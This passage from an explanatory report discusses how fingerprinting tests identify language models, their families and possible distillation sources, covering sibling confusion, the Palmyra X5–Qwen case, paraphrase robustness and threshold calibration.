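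Models from a vendor that reuses its post-training data are likely to sound alike. Refusals can separate vendors well, but a vendor may train all its models to refuse in the same words. When Pasquini and colleagues asked Google's Gemma models about themselves, the models declined with a sentence about protecting their "internal architecture or development process". No other model in the study gave that answer, so it identifies the Gemma family very well, but it doesn't help distinguish between the six Gemma models in the database.

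Shared post-training mostly causes tests to mistake a model for its sibling or to miss the substitution of one sibling for another. If two vendors post-train on the same public dataset, a test can also wrongly conclude that either vendor's model was derived from the other's.

### Training on another model's outputs

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its writing patterns without inheriting any of its weights. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, one on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and the other on answers from Gemma 2 9B. A classifier could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The copies started with identical weights, so the difference came from the answers they were trained on.

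This can lead a database search to return the teacher, and a derivation test to indicate that one model descends from the other when no weights have passed between them. An equality test is more likely to tell student and teacher apart. Modarres and colleagues' classifier distinguished students from teachers in 75% to 99.6% of cases across three pairs, so these students were at least as easy to separate from their teachers as most siblings are from each other.

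### Does the closest model reveal the family?

Bruckner assigned each model to the family of the other model with the most similar one-word answers. This method was right for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance. Some of the errors involved 17 models labelled "other", which belong to no common family. Without them, the method was right for about two thirds of models.

The rule's reliability varies a lot between families. Every model it assigned to GLM, the family of the Chinese company Z.ai, was a GLM model. It assigned about 44 models to Qwen, but only about 22 of them were Qwen models. Qwen had 30 models in the survey, more than any other family, so it had the most chances to supply the closest match. Other developers may also have built on Qwen's open models or trained on their answers.

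In Bruckner's survey, the rule found the documented parent of Cogito v2.1, which its developer built from a DeepSeek model. Cogito was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. At a similar distance, the rule pointed to the wrong family for Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B. NVIDIA built that model from Llama 3.3, but it was closer to Qwen models, at 0.303, than to any Llama model.

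Bruckner's explanation for Nemotron is that heavy post-training can erase the traces of a model's origin. That would explain why Nemotron moved away from Llama, but not why it ended up near Qwen. NVIDIA may have trained it on Qwen's answers, and the company's training records could show whether it did. Or the post-training may have moved Nemotron in no particular direction, and a Qwen model happened to be closest because there were so many of them. A comparison with the same number of models from each family would show how much the number of Qwen models matters. Nemotron's weights are public, so a white-box test could look for traces of Llama directly.

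### Is Palmyra X5 a Qwen model?

The distance between the one-word answers of Writer's Palmyra X5 and those of Qwen3 235B was only 0.141. Bruckner calls the two models statistically indistinguishable because the median distance between two halves of one model's answers was 0.140. That benchmark is slightly too generous, because each half normally has 15 answers per question, while comparisons between models apparently use all 30, and smaller samples are noisier. Two full samples from one endpoint should therefore be closer than 0.140, so there may be a small real difference between Palmyra and Qwen.

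Bruckner's 165 models form 13,530 pairs, and a search through that many will turn up some unusually close ones. But a distance this small is hard to put down to chance, which leaves several explanations that further tests could separate:

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway sent requests for Palmyra to a Qwen endpoint | Writer's own service gives clearly different answers | Writer's own service gives the same answers |
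| Writer serves Qwen's checkpoint under its own name | A large equality test finds no difference under matched settings | Differences remain after matching the settings |
| Writer trained Qwen's weights further | Small differences in ordinary answers, but strong agreement on targeted prompts made from Qwen's weights | Agreement on those prompts is no higher than for separately trained Qwen siblings |
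| Writer trained another model on Qwen's answers | Similar answers, but different token counts and little agreement on the targeted prompts | Agreement on the targeted prompts is as high as for known derivatives |
| Coincidence | The distance grows when the auditor asks new kinds of questions | The distance stays small |

The token counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a provider's request format can change them and a developer can use another company's tokenizer. Writer's training records would show whether it built on Qwen more directly than any test of the answers. If it did, that could be legitimate, depending on the licence.

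### Can a match show distillation?

A match can support a claim that one model was distilled from another, meaning trained on its outputs, but can't prove it alone. Three US security agencies made such a claim on September 8, 2026, when they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

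Rewriting a model's answers doesn't remove its characteristic traits. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers from five chat models, then trained a new classifier on the results:

| Version of the answers | Accuracy among five models (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

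The shuffled text shows that word choice alone identifies a model quite well, and the paraphrases and translations show that much of the pattern lies in the content of its answers. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased text and also removed its punctuation, capitals and formatting, and still identified the correct model out of eight 55.9% of the time. A developer who paraphrased a teacher model's answers before training a student on them might therefore still pass on a recognisable pattern, though neither study trained a student on rewritten text.

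A resemblance between two models' answers doesn't show how it arose. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier with one model left out at a time, then made it assign that model's answers to one of the others. It labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, which might suggest that Grok's developer had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. But the classifier also labelled 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers as those of Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic data. The version of ChatGPT in the test, GPT-4o, came out seven months before Phi-4 and can't have been trained on its answers. That resemblance must come from ChatGPT's influence on Phi-4 or from a source the two share.

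A Chinese model that resembles Claude or GPT could have learned from answers its developer collected through thousands of accounts, as in the US accusation. It could also have learned from a public dataset like UltraChat, from AI-written web pages, or from a third model that had learned from Claude. The finished model might look the same in each case. Unlike a fingerprint, account records could show who requested the answers and how many they collected.

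It works better to compare the suspected student with an earlier version of itself. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found it difficult to tell from a finished model alone whether a teacher had been used. It had more success measuring how much more strongly the later version preferred each candidate teacher's outputs than the earlier version did. This largely removes the effect of habits the model already had. For real models the answer can still be ambiguous, because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

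Several recent methods have identified the known teachers of distilled models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that other groups had then trained further. Its method identified the documented teacher every time, using only the models' current answers. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also identified the known teacher of every distilled model it tested, even when students of one teacher started from different base models. In a controlled experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) distinguished distilled from undistilled versions of a small model with 100% accuracy.

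These results show that distillation leaves a usable trace. But the tests that chose between teachers included the right one among the candidates, which an investigator can't count on. If the real teacher is missing, the closest match will probably be a relative of the teacher or another of its students. A failure to match doesn't clear a developer either, since later training can erase the traces of a model's origins, as it may have done with Nemotron.

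### Calibrating with siblings

An auditor can reduce these errors by including siblings, separately trained models from the same family, when setting a threshold. Hu and colleagues calibrated LLMPrint, their test for derivatives, on 13 models, including three from the Qwen family but none from the Llama or Mistral families. The thresholds for their Llama and Mistral source models were therefore set without scores from any siblings.

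Unrelated models agreed with the source on about 14% of LLMPrint's prompts, while derivatives agreed on about 60%. If the unrelated scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, LLMPrint's rule would put the threshold at about 21%. If separately trained siblings usually score about 30%, the test would wrongly flag nearly all of them as derivatives. An owner who included a few siblings in the calibration set could see this problem and raise the threshold to, say, 45%, which most derivatives would still exceed.

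Testing sibling models can also show that no threshold will work, as with the Pythia pair. The owner then needs a different kind of evidence, such as the order of the training data.

Researchers should also report the false-positive rate for siblings separately, although most families are too small to give a precise figure on their own. Zero false positives among ten independent siblings would still be compatible with a true rate of 26%, so researchers will have to combine results from several families. Chen's study is a useful example. Chen fixed the threshold before testing new pairs, and the new results showed that the perfect score on the first 12 pairs was misleading.

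### Asking questions that separate siblings

Most methods, including LLMmap, choose questions that work well on average, and pairs of models from the same family count for little in an average over many vendors. An auditor worried that one particular model has been swapped for another could instead choose the questions that best separate those two. For a larger database, the auditor could choose questions that maximise accuracy on the pair that is hardest to tell apart.

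The same idea applies to training LLMmap's network, because a random pair of models usually comes from different families. Using more pairs from the same family would make the network learn the smaller differences within a family. Pasquini and colleagues don't report trying this.

An auditor can start with questions that leave a model some freedom in how it answers. When Modarres and colleagues tested their eight-family classifier on new prompts, it was right 95.3% of the time on requests for arguments or advice, but only 35.9% of the time on requests to rewrite a given text. The given text fixes most of the content, which leaves less room for a model's own habits. Questions about identity sometimes help too, as they did with the Phi-3 models, although a system prompt could easily hide the difference. The auditor should choose questions using one set of answers and measure their accuracy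 on another, because the best of many candidate questions will look more accurate on the first set than it really is.

### Naming only the family

When a system can't tell which checkpoint is replying, it can name the family instead. Suppose it gives Llama 3.1 70B a probability of 45%, Llama 3.3 70B 40% and a Qwen model 15%. If those probabilities are accurate, answering "Llama 3.1 70B" would be right 45% of the time, while answering "a Llama model" would be right 85% of the time.

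ATLAS, a method by Ko and colleagues, identifies a model's family. It adapts a small language model to each family's writing, then attributes a text to the family whose adapted model predicts it best. Ko and colleagues trained it on the oldest of four versions from each of five families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. It identified the family correctly 99.7% of the time for those versions and 84.3% of the time for the three newer ones, compared with 72.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy fell to 74.3% when the newer models also wrote about unfamiliar subjects. A family name is therefore more durable than a checkpoint name, but a test for family still needs an "unknown" option and could misidentify a model like Nemotron.

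Identifying a model's family is enough to tell which developer's technology is behind a chatbot, but it doesn't help a customer who paid for Llama 3.1 70B and suspects that the provider is serving the 8B model, because both models belong to the same family.
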